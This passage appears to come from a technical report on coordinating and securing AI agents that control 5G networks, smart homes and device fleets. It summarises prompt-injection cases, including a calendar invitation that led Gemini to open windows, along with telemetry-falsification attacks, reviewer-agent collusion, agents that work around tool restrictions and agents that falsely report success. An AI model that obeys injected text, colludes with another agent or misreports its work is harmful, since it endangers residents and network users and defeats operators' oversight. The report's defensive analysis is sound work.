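*Taming the Agentic RAN* measured a similar conflict using real 5G software and a simulated radio. One agent gave a slice more resource blocks when the slice's delay exceeded 18 ms. The other, an energy agent, lowered the cap on the total number of blocks when it detected unused capacity. It therefore treated the spare blocks that kept delay low as waste. Both agents followed fixed rules, so the experiment tests how agents interact, not how language models reason.

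The researchers ran each arrangement five times. In the table, a slice "misses" when a measurement doesn't meet its target, which was 18 ms for the first slice and 8 Mbit/s for the second.

| Arrangement | Movement of the cap, in blocks | Delay slice misses | Throughput slice misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0 | 82.8% | 0.6% |
| Delay agent alone | 0 | 81.7% | 55.0% |
| Both agents | 8.4 | 84.5% | 40.2% |
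| Both agents with an arbiter | 0.4 | 92.9% | 0.3% |

The cap moved much more without the arbiter and not at all when the delay agent ran alone. When the researchers raised traffic again, the cap moved again in only three of the five runs, so the evidence for a lasting cycle is modest.

The paper also says the arbiter protected the throughput slice from uncoordinated agents. But the delay agent alone did more damage to that slice than both agents did together, so much of the harm came from one poorly constrained agent. The delay results are weak evidence, because the simulated radio missed the delay target most of the time even with no agents. On both service targets, leaving the settings alone worked about as well as running two agents and an arbiter, or better.

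In this experiment, the arbiter rejected 548 proposals. Of these, 537 broke a simple rule about which combinations of settings are possible, because the slices' shares would have exceeded the cap. It rejected the other 11 because of the waiting time.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Nezami, Bano and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Risk Pathways in Cooperative Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, name three ways groups of agents fail. One is miscoordination, where agents take incompatible actions because their information is incomplete or inconsistent, even if they share a goal. For example, two agents detect that cell A is full, and each moves 50 phones to cell B, which has room for only 60.

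In this classification, conflict comes from agents having different goals, as with the energy and balancing agents. O-RAN uses "conflict" for any clash between control decisions, whatever the cause. Collusion is cooperation against the operator's interests. For example, an agent that reviews another agent's changes might approve all of them because both agents score higher when work is completed.

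Miscoordination, conflicting goals and collusion need different remedies. Sharing information can prevent agents from miscoordinating, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between their goals. It can also make collusion easier, so an operator may want to keep a reviewing agent separate from the agents it reviews.

Nezami and colleagues studied miscoordination in a team of GPT-3.5-turbo agents that answered questions about managing an O-RAN network. A planner proposed solutions and a coordinator chose one. An allocator then wrote a resource plan in pseudo-code, a coder turned it into a program, and an analyser checked the program. Each agent had a persona, a description of its working style, such as "minimalist" for the coder. The researchers tried 32 combinations of personas on five questions, with five runs of each, and let the agents remember earlier runs.

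The analyser's average score rose from about 10 in the first run to between 46 and 48 in later runs, where higher scores mean fewer problems. The match between the allocator's plan and the coder's program averaged 81 to 85 with minimalist coders and 73 to 87 with default ones. The outputs of successive runs also became more alike. But some of the largest differences between runs came from teams with a minimalist coder, so agents that agree closely with each other can still produce a different answer in the next run.

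The study is weak evidence about real networks. It scored plans and code, not their effects on phones, and GPT-3.5-turbo was already an old model in 2025. Many of the lowest scores came from teams with a "strict" analyser, which may simply have marked more harshly. The paper also reports a median of 1 for the first run but a lowest score of 5, which is impossible.

### Sending messages over the network they control

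When agents share information over the network they control, a change to the network can delay the message that tells the other agents about it.

Suppose the energy agent switches off cell A at 20:00:00 and sends an update to a balancing agent at another site. Traffic diverted from cell A crowds the link between them, so the update, though complete and correct, takes 12 s to arrive. At 20:00:04, the balancing agent starts its calculation with a record that still shows cell A as on. At 20:00:10, it orders 30 phones to move to cell A, and the handovers fail.

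In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this state inconsistency. They point out that reliable delivery doesn't prevent it, because an update can arrive after the receiving agent has decided. They propose choosing together which messages to send and which radio resources to use for them, so that the most useful updates arrive in time. They tested this only in a simulation of cars at a junction, so their argument about network management is still untested. An operator can already reserve capacity for agents' messages and have the handover tool check that the target cell is on before running a command.

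Security checks on messages can also give false confidence. A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but not that the content is true. Suppose a crashed counter reports zero phones in busy cell C, and one agent sends a signed message saying that the cell is empty. A second agent verifies the signature and repeats the claim in its own signed message. An arbiter that counts agents now finds two trusted sources in agreement, although both rely on the same broken counter. (The same route lets a compromised agent spread false instructions.)

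Hu and colleagues recommend labeling each message with its verified source and keeping that label when the content enters an agent's memory or contributes to a new result. If the labels showed that the two claims came from the same original counter, the arbiter could count them as one, but it still couldn't detect that the counter was wrong.

### Priorities, locks, arbiters and negotiation

Ranking the agents is the simplest way to settle a conflict, but it doesn't solve the problem at cell A, because a ranking only settles requests made at the same time and these agents act in turn. Suppose the balancing agent outranks the energy agent. At 20:10 the neighbours are at 60%, so the balancing agent requests nothing and the energy agent switches the cell off.

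A lock keeps a decision in force for a limited time. O-RAN SC's *Conflict Management via E2 Guidance* (2023), a design from the community that develops open-source O-RAN software, records which settings an xApp has changed and keeps each record until a timer expires. Other xApps can ask whether a planned change would conflict with a recorded one, but they don't have to ask, and the record doesn't prevent them from making a conflicting change. The design covers only direct conflicts and leaves indirect ones for later.

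Locks also favour whichever agent acts first. For example, an energy agent could lock a cell off just before an emergency. Letting higher-ranked agents override the lock solves this. For cell A, it gives the same result as the waiting time that applies only after a cell comes back on.

A central arbiter can compare the agents' goals as well as their commands. *xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which xApps submit performance targets and do not directly control the base station. The arbiter treats physical limits and the operator's rules as fixed, then looks for an action that meets all the firm targets. If none exists, it minimises the shortfalls in the operator's order of priority and reports to the agents which targets it relaxed, by how much, and which limits made this necessary.

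In the cell A example, the energy agent might request at most two active cells, and the balancing agent might request a load of at most 65% in each. At 20:00, the arbiter would find that it couldn't meet both targets and, if the load target had priority, would keep cell A on. It would still have both targets at 20:10, so the cycle wouldn't start.

Xia and colleagues tested the arbiter with xApps that used ChatGPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents used its feedback to correct unachievable requests within three rounds. Targets went unmet in 24–29% of rounds with the arbiter, compared with 79–99% with the alternatives. Some of this improvement presumably came from agents requesting less rather than from better service. In radio tests, the arbiter issued a safe action every 100 ms, even when its calculation ran late, because it always kept a verified action in reserve.

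The safety guarantee covers only the limits and rules that someone has given the arbiter, and only xApps under one controller. *COMIX* (2025) points out that xApps on different controllers can conflict where their areas meet, and that an xApp can contradict an rApp's policy. An operator would need another arbiter, or at least common rules, for those cases.

Negotiation suits agents that represent different companies, since the companies may not all accept a single ranking. Chatzistefandinis describes Agoran, in which agents for each party bargain through a mediator over options that an optimiser has already calculated. No option can be improved for one party without making it worse for another. On a 5G test network, the agents reached agreement in one round. Compared with a fixed allocation, Agoran raised throughput for ordinary data by 37% and cut delay for time-critical traffic by 73%.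 This comparison doesn't show how much the bargaining contributed, because the optimiser might have done about as well by choosing an option directly.

When agents control the same setting, an operator could start with locks that higher-ranked agents can override, because these need few resources and are easy to test. Agents that affect the same outcome through different settings need an arbiter that is given their goals. *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a report by the mobile operators' alliance NGMN, proposes that agents negotiate conflicts that have limited impact. Conflicts that are risky or cross several parts of the network would go to a supervising agent or an agreed procedure, with engineers as the last resort.

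### Knowing which agent did what

All of these remedies require the network to tell the agents apart. If both agents in the cell A example used one account called "automation", the log would show that account switching the cell off and on 12 times an hour. An engineer might conclude that one agent was faulty and disable the wrong one. With separate accounts, the log would clearly show the two agents alternating.

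NGMN's report recommends giving every agent a provable identity and narrow permissions. It also recommends granting access just before a task and letting it expire soon afterwards, so an energy agent that works only at night would be unable to switch cells on or off at noon. The identity should last as long as the agent does, so that the agent's history stays attached to it.

A lasting identity can mislead staff if the agent changes. NGMN notes that an agent that once passed certification may fail it after further learning. The log should record the model and prompt versions along with the agent's name, so that staff don't credit a new version with the old one's track record.

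Delegation makes decisions harder to trace. In NGMN's examples, a supervising agent passes a task to a radio agent, which passes part of it to another. If the log names only the last agent, staff can see which agent switched off a cell, but not why. A useful log entry would include the original goal, each agent that passed the task on, the readings used to make the decision, the old and new settings, and the rule or arbiter that allowed the change.

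NGMN also proposes giving agents more responsibility as their performance scores improve. For agents that share cells, those scores should include how often other agents reversed their changes. Otherwise, both agents in the cell A example could gain responsibility after spending an evening reversing each other's changes.

There are no common standards for this yet. NGMN's report finds that existing frameworks don't define how to manage agents' identities across different parts of a network, and that the industry has no widely adopted way for agents from different suppliers to communicate. Its project leads told Fierce Network that they don't know how far operators have introduced agent identities. An operator that buys agents from two companies may therefore have to build the common log and accounts itself.

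## Protecting the agent from false data and hostile instructions

Separate accounts and a common log show which agent made a change, but not whether an outsider led the agent to make it. An attacker who can't log in to the network's equipment may still be able to supply something the agent reads. The crashed counter in cell C reported zero phones by accident, but someone who wanted the cell off could falsify the same figure, and the agent would respond the same way.

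### Where outsiders' data gets in

A conventional control application reads a fixed set of measurements. According to Mayhoub and colleagues, an agentic system also needs intents, logs, policies, standards, tool descriptions, past decisions and feedback. Much of this is text, and people who don't work for the operator can write or influence some of it.

| Input | Who may control its content | Example of harm |
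|---|---|---|
| Device reports | The device's owner, or someone who has taken it over | A phone reports a worse signal than it has and gets extra resource blocks |
| Shared database on the controller | Any app with write access | A busy cell appears to be empty |
| Third-party apps | The supplier, or someone who tampered with the supplier's software | An app passes altered summaries to other apps |
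| Logs and tickets | Customers, contractors, any device that creates log entries | A complaint includes a sentence worded as an order to the agent |
| Device names | Customers | A router's name contains such an order |
| Web pages | Anyone | An event listing gives a false attendance figure |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier | A changed description leads the agent to use the wrong tool |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the agent saved earlier | A false claim affects a decision weeks later |

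A false measurement can mislead any controller that relies on it, whether a fixed rule, a neural network or an LLM. Prompt injection, in which a model takes text in its data as an instruction, is specific to LLMs. A conventional program stores or displays a device's name without interpreting it, but an LLM receives the name in the same sequence of text as the operator's goal and the tool descriptions. Nothing in that format reliably stops the LLM from obeying an instruction in the name.

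Prompt injection can also do a wider range of damage than false data. A false load figure leads the energy-saving agent to choose the wrong cells to switch off, whereas an injected instruction can give it a different task, which may involve any tool its account allows. Gajjar and Shah describe a hypothetical log entry containing an instruction for the model to drop its priority rules and give an unverified device as much bandwidth as possible. They warn that if one protocol connects the agent to the radio, transport and core networks, an injection at the edge could spread to all three.

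### What a signature proves

O-RAN's security rules rely heavily on digital certificates. The controller verifies each app's identity, checks that nobody has altered the software package, and encrypts the connection. These measures stop an outsider from impersonating an approved app or changing a message in transit. They also help staff trace a false reading to its sender.

Signatures on measurements, like those on messages between agents, don't show that the content is true. If an attacker takes over a base station, the station will sign false measurements with a valid key. Hu and colleagues point out that a message from an authenticated sender can also contain a prompt injection.

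A signed app can also misbehave. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which signed xApps used unprotected interfaces to extract data or influence scheduling. Malicious code can stay inactive until the operator has approved the app, and most controllers don't monitor an app's behavior after that.

One partial remedy is to check the app's code while it runs. In *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN*, Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025) had the controller request a fingerprint of an xApp's in-memory code from the xApp every five seconds, and compared it with the approved version. The check detected every modification they tried and took about 0.67 ms per megabyte of code. But an app that was already malicious when the operator approved it would pass, because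 its code wouldn't have changed.

### Experiments with falsified telemetry

Gajjar and colleagues attacked two O-RAN apps that used conventional neural networks rather than LLMs. They assumed the attacker had a malicious app on the controller that could read and change the telemetry other apps use. An app might get this access legitimately or because someone set its permissions too broadly. The attacker didn't know how the target app worked, but could watch its inputs and decisions and use them to find small changes to the data that would cause errors.

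The first target was an xApp that detects jamming, running on an over-the-air 4G and 5G test network. With falsified data, it failed to detect a jammer correctly, so the base station kept a fixed coding scheme instead of adapting to the interference. More blocks arrived damaged and throughput fell. Calculating a new change to the data for every reading took 1.4 to 4 s with the larger models the researchers tried, too slow for an xApp's control loop. A single change calculated in advance and applied to every reading avoided this delay, so a fast control loop offers little protection.

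The second target was a power-saving rApp that switches off capacity cells, which add bandwidth at busy times. The researchers trained it on 40 days of data from a city's mobile network and measured the attack's effect in a commercial emulator. The attack switched off two of six capacity cells at peak time. Their users moved to the cell that provides basic coverage, and total throughput dropped suddenly.

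The attacker, using a single change calculated in advance, got the exact decision it wanted in at most 69% of attempts, even with the largest changes tested. With changes a fifth as large, the best rate was 15%. A check that limits how far the data can be from the truth would therefore make this version of the attack much less reliable. Calculating a separate change for each reading worked more often, but took about 30 minutes for 500 readings. Two standard ways of training a neural network to resist altered data increased the size of the change needed, but didn't stop the attack.

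Detection looks more promising, at least under favourable conditions. Alimohammadi and colleagues trained another conventional neural network to recognise how six measurements per phone normally change over ten successive reports. They tested it on FlexRIC, a software controller used in research, with an emulated network of 50 phones. The false data increased the average and spread of the measurements by factors of 1.2 to 1.5. The detector caught 98.0 to 99.4% of the falsified records and wrongly flagged 0.01 to 0.02% of the genuine ones. The detector and a filter for malicious messages together delayed the data by an average of 7 ms with 50 phones and 77 ms with 500, which is acceptable for an xApp that works in one-second cycles.

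Even at this low rate of false alarms, if 500 phones each send a report every second, the detector processes 1.8 million records an hour and wrongly flags 180 to 360 of them. Software can discard those records with little harm, but engineers couldn't investigate each one.

The detection rate may also be lower against a real attacker. The researchers trained the detector on the same kind of falsification they used to test it, and they warn that it may miss gradual changes. The emulator left out fading and other radio effects that could make genuine data look suspicious.

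A more serious limitation is that they assumed the controller was trustworthy. Their detector checks reports as they arrive and then stores them in a database for other apps. A malicious app with write access to that database could alter the records after the check. Gajjar and colleagues gave their attacker this kind of access, so the detector's results don't show that it would have stopped that attack.

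### A language model as the detector

Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN*, tested an LLM as a detector rather than a controller. They gave Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) 1,016 messages of the kind phones and networks use to set up connections, 20 of which belonged to a denial-of-service attack. They assumed that a malicious app could write to the shared database, and replaced letters in five messages with similar-looking characters from other alphabets.

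Conventional detectors crashed at the first altered message. The LLM processed every message, in 0.03 to 0.07 s each, but detected the attacks poorly. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was between 0.09 and 0.32 out of 1. At 0.32, a detector that caught ten of the 20 attacks would also raise about 33 false alarms. Most of the conventional detectors scored above 0.75 on unaltered messages.

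Ordinary software can prevent the crash without a language model by rejecting any message name that the mobile standards don't define as valid. Dayaratne and colleagues point out that simple error handling might leave altered messages unexamined, but the software can avoid this by also reporting invalid names as suspicious.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that attacks an LLM controlling a radio network. It is therefore unknown how often an instruction in a log or device name would change such an agent's actions, or whether an LLM would notice falsified telemetry more often than the neural networks did. Nobody seems to have measured how many good actions the defences would block, either.

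### The calendar invitation

The closest evidence comes from household assistants. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that a calendar invitation could lead Google's Gemini assistant to operate devices in a home. The invitation contained an instruction. When the user later asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the invitation with the rest of the calendar and followed the instruction. In the demonstrations, it opened windows and turned on a boiler.

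The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks, using only their own accounts. They needed no special equipment or access to the model's internals. Some of the attacks had digital effects, such as deleting calendar events or revealing emails. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, on a scale they adapted from a car-security standard. These ratings are judgments of severity and likelihood, not measured success rates. On this scale, turning on a boiler has a moderate effect on safety, while opening a window has a severe one because a burglar could get in.

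Nassi and colleagues reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google responded by requiring confirmation for more of the sensitive actions, handling web links more strictly, and adding classifiers that look for injected instructions. It says it deployed these measures to all users before the researchers published their findings. The researchers estimated that such measures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

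In its statement, Google described the attack techniques as "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on its products. Google was more cautious in April 2026, when it wrote that indirect prompt injection, the kind that arrives in content from other people, isn't a problem that a company can solve once and move on from.

Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian also combines text from the public with tools that have physical effects. It uses one of the Gemini 2.5 models, which Google says it trained to resist injected instructions. An operator that builds an agent on such a model benefits from this training, but probably has to add its own confirmations and filters.

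### What each defence stops and costs

| Defence | What it can stop | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating data from commands | Most instructions in outside text | False values in the permitted fields | Lost detail and extra software |
| Cross-checking independent measurements | False readings from one source | Sources falsified together | A second measurement and some delay |
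| Narrow write permissions | Apps that alter other apps' data | False reports from devices and base stations | Set-up and regular audits |
| Anomaly detection | Sudden or unusual changes in the data | Slow changes and unfamiliar attacks | False alarms and processing time |
| Confirmation of physical actions | Actions that a person recognises as wrong | Harmful actions that look reasonable | People's time and attention |

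Separating data from commands is the most effective defense against prompt injection. Suppose an agent uses event listings to plan network capacity. A first model, which has no tools, reads each web page and fills in a form with the place, date and expected attendance. Ordinary software checks that every entry has the right type and a plausible value, and the agent that controls the network sees only the form. If an instruction on the page takes over the first model, it can only make that model enter false values.

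A false attendance of 80,000 would still pass if the venue were large enough. The operator can limit the harm by allowing the agent to add capacity based on web data, but never to switch off a cell. The agent also loses anything that doesn't fit the form, such as a note that the doors will open two hours early.

Other text is easier to handle. The agent can refer to devices by number, and software can add their names when it shows results to staff. The operator can keep an approved copy of every tool description and have a person review any change. The source labels that Hu and colleagues recommend would let staff delete everything in the agent's memory that came from a bad source, and could also restrict what the agent may do with the information.

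Training a model to recognise hostile text is useful, but attackers can adapt. In tests of Gemini 2.0's defences, adapting the attacks raised their success rate in 16 of 24 cases, SecurityWeek reports. Gemini 2.0 is an old model, and Google has since used automated attacks of this kind to train later Gemini models. An operator should still prefer limits that work even when the model is fooled.

Cross-checking is the main protection against false measurements. Suppose a cell with a 20 MHz channel reports using 10% of its resource blocks, while the core network is delivering 60 Mbit/s to it. Even at an excellent SINR of 30 dB, the whole channel could carry at most about 200 Mbit/s in a single data stream, so a tenth of the blocks could carry only about 20 Mbit/s. One of the figures must be wrong, and the agent shouldn't switch the cell off. The check only works if the attacker can't change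 both figures, so they shouldn't come from the same database.

An attacker can still make changes too small for the cross-check to detect, but a fixed rule limits their effect. If the rule allows a cell to be off only when its load is below 25%, and the attacker can shift the reading by at most 3 percentage points undetected, only cells with a true load below 28% are at risk. A neural network or LLM usually offers no such guarantee, because a small change in its input can have a large effect on its output. Applying a fixed rule to the model's decisions is therefore worthwhile.

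Restricting write permissions would have prevented the attack on the power-saving rApp, provided the malicious app had no other way to change the telemetry. An app that analyses traffic needs only to read the measurements. If it produces new data, it can write them to its own area, where other apps can see which app produced them.

The same reasoning applies to a language model. In *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN* (2026), the model interprets telemetry and prepares changes but doesn't carry them out. The design also regulates the flow of events so that a burst can't overwhelm the model. An injected instruction could still produce a misleading diagnosis, which an engineer might believe.

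Ordinary software should write confirmation requests, because injected text could influence the wording if the model wrote them. The software should generate each request from the tool call and include what prompted the action, for example "Open bedroom window, after reading an invitation from an unknown sender". Asking about every window is reasonable when an assistant opens a few a day, but nobody could give proper attention to each of a network agent's 500 daily changes.

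### Testing with harmless instructions

Operators can gather some of the missing evidence themselves. In an isolated copy of the system, they can put a harmless instruction, such as an order to read a dummy counter, in each field that outsiders can write to. If the agent reads the counter, text in that field can control its behaviour. Falsified measurements need a separate test, because an agent that ignores hostile text may still rely on false numbers.

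A good result here is weaker evidence than a good result in a test of accidental errors. The 3/n limit holds only for attempts like the ones tested, and an attacker can keep trying new wording until one works. The test can therefore show that a field is dangerous but not that it is safe. When deciding which tools to give an agent that reads outside text, the operator should assume that a hostile instruction will eventually get through and ask what the agent could then do with those tools.

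## Controlling homes and fleets of connected devices

Households have no operations centre to catch an agent's mistakes, whereas a mobile operator has engineers on duty, detailed logs and often a second measurement to compare with the first. If an agent turns off the heating on a January night, the residents may not notice until they wake up cold.

Household requests are also vaguer than an operator's intents. In *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of language models in simulated homes, the request "The room is too dark" could call for a lamp or for open curtains. It is even less clear what an agent should do in response to another request, "I am going to rest for a while".

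The devices come from many makers, so the same value can mean different things on different devices. *From Ideal to Real* (Li, Ban and colleagues, 2026) simulates a home where 1 means "on" for a heater but "closed" for a window, so an agent that sends 1 to open the window will keep it shut.

Most homes have few sensors, and a motion sensor may give the same reading for an empty room as for one where someone is asleep. *HomeLoop* (2026), which tests agents that control a robot as well as household devices, points out that an agent without a robot or camera can read what a device reports but can't look for the cause.

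Mistakes also have more direct effects than they do in a radio network. A badly tilted antenna slows people's data, but a wrong command to a boiler, lock, valve or machine can injure someone or damage property, and reversing the command doesn't undo the harm.

### How a household request goes wrong

Suppose a resident of a home with two bedrooms says, "Turn off the bedroom heater tonight." The table shows six ways an agent could get this wrong.

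| Failure | What the agent does | A check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong device | Turns off the heater in the baby's room | Ask which room, if more than one matches |
| Impossible command | Finds that the heater has no remote switch and shuts down the boiler instead | Reject calls to devices outside the request |
| Unrelated changes | Turns off everything in the bedroom, including a medical alarm | Compare the state of every device before and after |
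| Missed danger | Turns the heater off although it is −10°C outside and the window is open | A fixed rule that keeps every room above 8°C |
| Lasting automation | Creates a rule that turns the heater off every night | An end date for every rule, unless the resident asked for repetition |
| False report of success | Says the heater is off when it is offline and still running | Read the device's reported state before answering |

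An agent can easily create a lasting automation by mistake. In the schedule format that SMH-Bench uses, "0 0 22 27 6 ? 2024" runs once, at 10 p.m. on 27 June 2024, and "0 0 22 * * ? *" runs at 10 p.m. every night. Both schedules are valid and do the right thing on the first evening, so if the resident makes the request in June, the mistake may go unnoticed until the weather turns cold.

An agent that misses a danger has often acted too early. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents that act on the physical world, describes a test of whether the evidence available at the time justified an action. In every configuration tested, including commercial coding agents, the agents attempted a large share of their actions before finishing the required investigation.

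### SMH-Bench: checking what happened in the home

Researchers at the appliance maker Midea and several universities built SMH-Bench, a benchmark of 1,100 tasks in homes that range from small flats with a few devices to a house with 31 rooms and 135 devices. GPT-5 generated the tasks, and people checked them.

When a task involves changing devices, software compares the final state of the home with the state the request called for. The model fails the task if any other device has changed, and its own report of success does not count. For automations, the software checks both when they would run and what they would do.

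The researchers tested 13 models. These are the success rates of five of them when they had to look up device states with tools:

| Model | One device | Several devices | Vague request | Automation | Average of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 84.4% | 92.0% | 64.0% | 85.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 81.2% | 91.3% | 68.7% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 78.0% | 84.7% | 49.3% | 79.6% |
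| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.3% | 52.8% | 85.3% | 64.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.3% | 45.6% | 72.0% | 21.3% | 56.5% |

Even the model with the best score on commands for one device would fail often enough to be annoying in daily use. If a household gives 20 such commands a day, a model that succeeds 94% of the time fails about once a day. Automations are a bigger concern, because a wrong one can keep running after everyone has forgotten it.

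Gemini's success rate on requests involving several devices fell from 95% in the smallest homes to 74% in the largest, and DeepSeek's fell from 81% to 14%. A successful demonstration in a small flat is therefore poor evidence that an agent will work in a hotel or a care home.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 91% of vague requests correctly when it could look things up step by step, but only 61% when it received a full description of the home and had to answer at once. Across all the tasks it had to answer at once, it acted 46 times when it should have asked a question, and asked 14 times when it should have acted. GPT-5.4 more often made the opposite mistake, asking 60 times when it should have acted and acting 25 times when it should have asked. A buyer should ask for both error counts, since an unnecessary question is usually much less harmful than an unjustified action.

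In one failure, a model found the right water heater and the right command but left out the required water quantity and temperature. The simulator rejected the call, so the water stayed cold. In another, a model was allowed ten tool calls to prepare a room for guests. It used most of them to inspect lights, adjusted only one, and never got to the air conditioning or music.

The scores don't measure how dangerous the failures were, because a lamp at the wrong brightness counts the same as an unlocked door. The simulator also carries out every valid command immediately, so the test can't show whether an agent would notice that a real device was asleep or offline.

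### SmartBench: noticing that something is wrong

An agent might follow every request correctly and still fail to notice a tap that has been running for hours. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognise such anomalies. Half of its 4,400 samples are normal and half are anomalous. Some are snapshots of 62 devices, in which an anomaly might be a heater and air conditioner that are both on. Others are sequences of up to 4,732 events, in which an anomaly might be a humidifier that runs while the humidity keeps falling.

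In this table, "found" is the share of anomalous samples that the model flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of normal samples that it flagged.

| Model | Snapshots: found | Snapshots: false alarms | Sequences: found | Sequences: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.9% | 5.5% | 48.8% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 29.7% | 79.8% | 59.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 41.8% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
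| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.5% | 21.9% | 83.7% | 76.5% |

Faults are much rarer in real homes than in this test. If an assistant checks a snapshot every hour, or 720 times a month, and one snapshot shows a real fault, GPT-5, which had the lowest false-alarm rate, would have a 69% chance of catching it. It would also raise about 40 false alarms, so the resident would probably turn the alerts off.

The models were even worse at identifying which devices were responsible. The best average score was 0.49 for snapshots and 0.37 for sequences, where 1 means naming exactly the right devices. An agent that acted on its diagnosis would therefore often switch off the wrong appliance.

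These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Zou and colleagues also created the anomalies artificially, and GPT-5 generated some of the normal samples, which may have helped it recognise them as normal. A short program can detect many of the dangerous states without using a language model, for example when the heater and air conditioner are both on or a tap has run for an hour. The model can then explain the alert to the resident.

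### An agent in Home Assistant

In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) connected agents to Home Assistant, a widely used open-source program that controls devices from many makers. They gave each agent a fixed set of tools and a temporary access token that the user could revoke at any time. No tool could reach the operating system or the network settings. The home contained dummy devices and some real ones, such as a light, but nothing critical.

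The agents switched lights on and off and wrote working automations. When the researchers told them to use restricted functions, the agents couldn't, but they tried to get the same information with the tools they were allowed to use. Whoever sets such restrictions still has to consider what each permitted tool could reveal.

Home Assistant already has a narrower interface for language models. The researchers rejected it because it excludes administrative tasks, but it may be the better choice for a household that only wants help with lights and heating.

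The main test used 250 requests that mix possible and impossible instructions for several devices, taken from the earlier benchmark HomeBench. A Grok 4 model with an automatically improved prompt scored highest, at 89.9%, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reached 88.6%. Two smaller models scored no more than 53%. Every model except Grok scored lower when it worked in steps, with or without reviewing its own mistakes, than when it gave a single answer.

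These are F1 scores, which give partial credit. If a request calls for five commands and the agent sends all five but also unlocks the front door, it has sent 100% of the right commands, and five of the six commands it sent (83%) are right. Its F1 score is 91%, higher than any model's average in this test.

For a second test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote cases about recovering from failures, and the researchers checked them. The cases include power cuts, cloud outages, conflicting sensor readings, bad updates and threats to life. On the 25 cases used for testing, average scores ranged from 33% to 49%, each with a margin of error of roughly 5 to 10 points.

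Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez's figures hardly support their conclusion that working in steps helps with recovery. Averaged over the six models, a single answer scored 43.4%, and the two stepwise methods scored 43.5% and 42.3%. With only two or three test cases per type of failure, the results are also very weak evidence about any one type, such as threats to life.

### A faulty update for 100,000 meters

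A company that manages many identical devices has an operations centre, but one command can reach all of them. If an engineer tells an agent to "update the meters" and the tool accepts any list of devices, the agent may update every meter the company owns.

Suppose an electricity company has 100,000 meters that each normally report once a day, a site visit costs €120, and a firmware update will disable an older radio module found in 4,000 of the meters. The company can send the update to every meter on the same night or in stages, to 100 meters, then 1,000 more, then 10,000 more, and then the rest. It picks the meters for each stage at random and investigates any that stop reporting.

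| Release | Updated before detection | Failed | Cost of site visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 100,000 | 4,000 | €480,000 |
| In stages, detected after the first | 100 | 4 | €480 |
| In stages, detected after the second | 1,100 | 44 | €5,280 |
| In stages, detected after the third | 11,100 | 444 | €53,280 |

The first stage will probably reveal the fault, since 100 randomly chosen meters have only a 1.7% chance (0.96^100) of including none of the older ones. If the company updates every meter at once, ten technicians each making eight visits a day will need 50 working days to reach the failed ones.

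The costs assume that remote recovery fails, which is likely when the update has disabled the radio. Keeping the old firmware in a second area of memory doesn't help by itself, because the new version starts normally and nothing triggers a return to the old one. The meter should therefore go back to the old version if it can't reach the server for, say, 48 hours. If this rescued 95% of the failed meters, the simultaneous release would need 200 visits, costing €24,000.

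Staging can also fail. If the company chooses its early meters from a new housing estate, none of them may have the older radio, in which case all 4,000 failures will come in the last stage. Each early stage should therefore include every hardware version. Stages can also be too close together. If the fault appears only after a week, when a memory log fills up, and the stages are a day apart, the whole fleet will have the update before the first meter fails.

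Waiting more than a week between stages would solve this but would delay the main release by over three weeks. That delay is a serious problem if attackers are already exploiting the flaw the update repairs, so the company might accept shorter waits for an urgent security update. An engineer should make that decision. The update tool should enforce the size of each stage and the waiting time so that an agent can't override them.

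### Machines that can injure people

Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, from pumps and power stations to fire controls and door access in large buildings. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the American cyber security agency CISA, published advice on using AI in these systems. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) states that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

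Safety here means protecting people and property from physical harm. The warning therefore covers using an LLM to decide whether a boiler's pressure is too high for it to keep running, but doesn't rule out using one to suggest when to service the boiler.

According to CISA, operators typically use predictive models, such as those that detect unusual vibration, close to the machines. They typically use LLMs in business systems, possibly with data exported from the plant. CISA prefers arrangements in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no permanent connection back in.

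An LLM could read vibration data exported from a water pump and recommend replacing a bearing next month. A conventional controller would run the pump, and a separate cut-out would stop the motor if it overheated. If the model invented a reading or followed a hostile instruction, the result would be a bad recommendation, which an engineer could check by measuring the vibration.

CISA advises operators to limit AI control of equipment when no person is involved, because problems can grow before staff notice them. It doesn't forbid AI control. It also recommends that operators keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation, test AI on non-production equipment first, and train staff so they can still run the plant without AI.

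The advice is voluntary and based on the agencies' judgment rather than experiments on LLMs. It also predates the models of 2026, but a better model wouldn't remove all of the agencies' concerns. They note that AI systems may not meet the certification standards for safety equipment, and that nobody yet knows whether the available methods for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for industrial use.

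### Which actions may run alone

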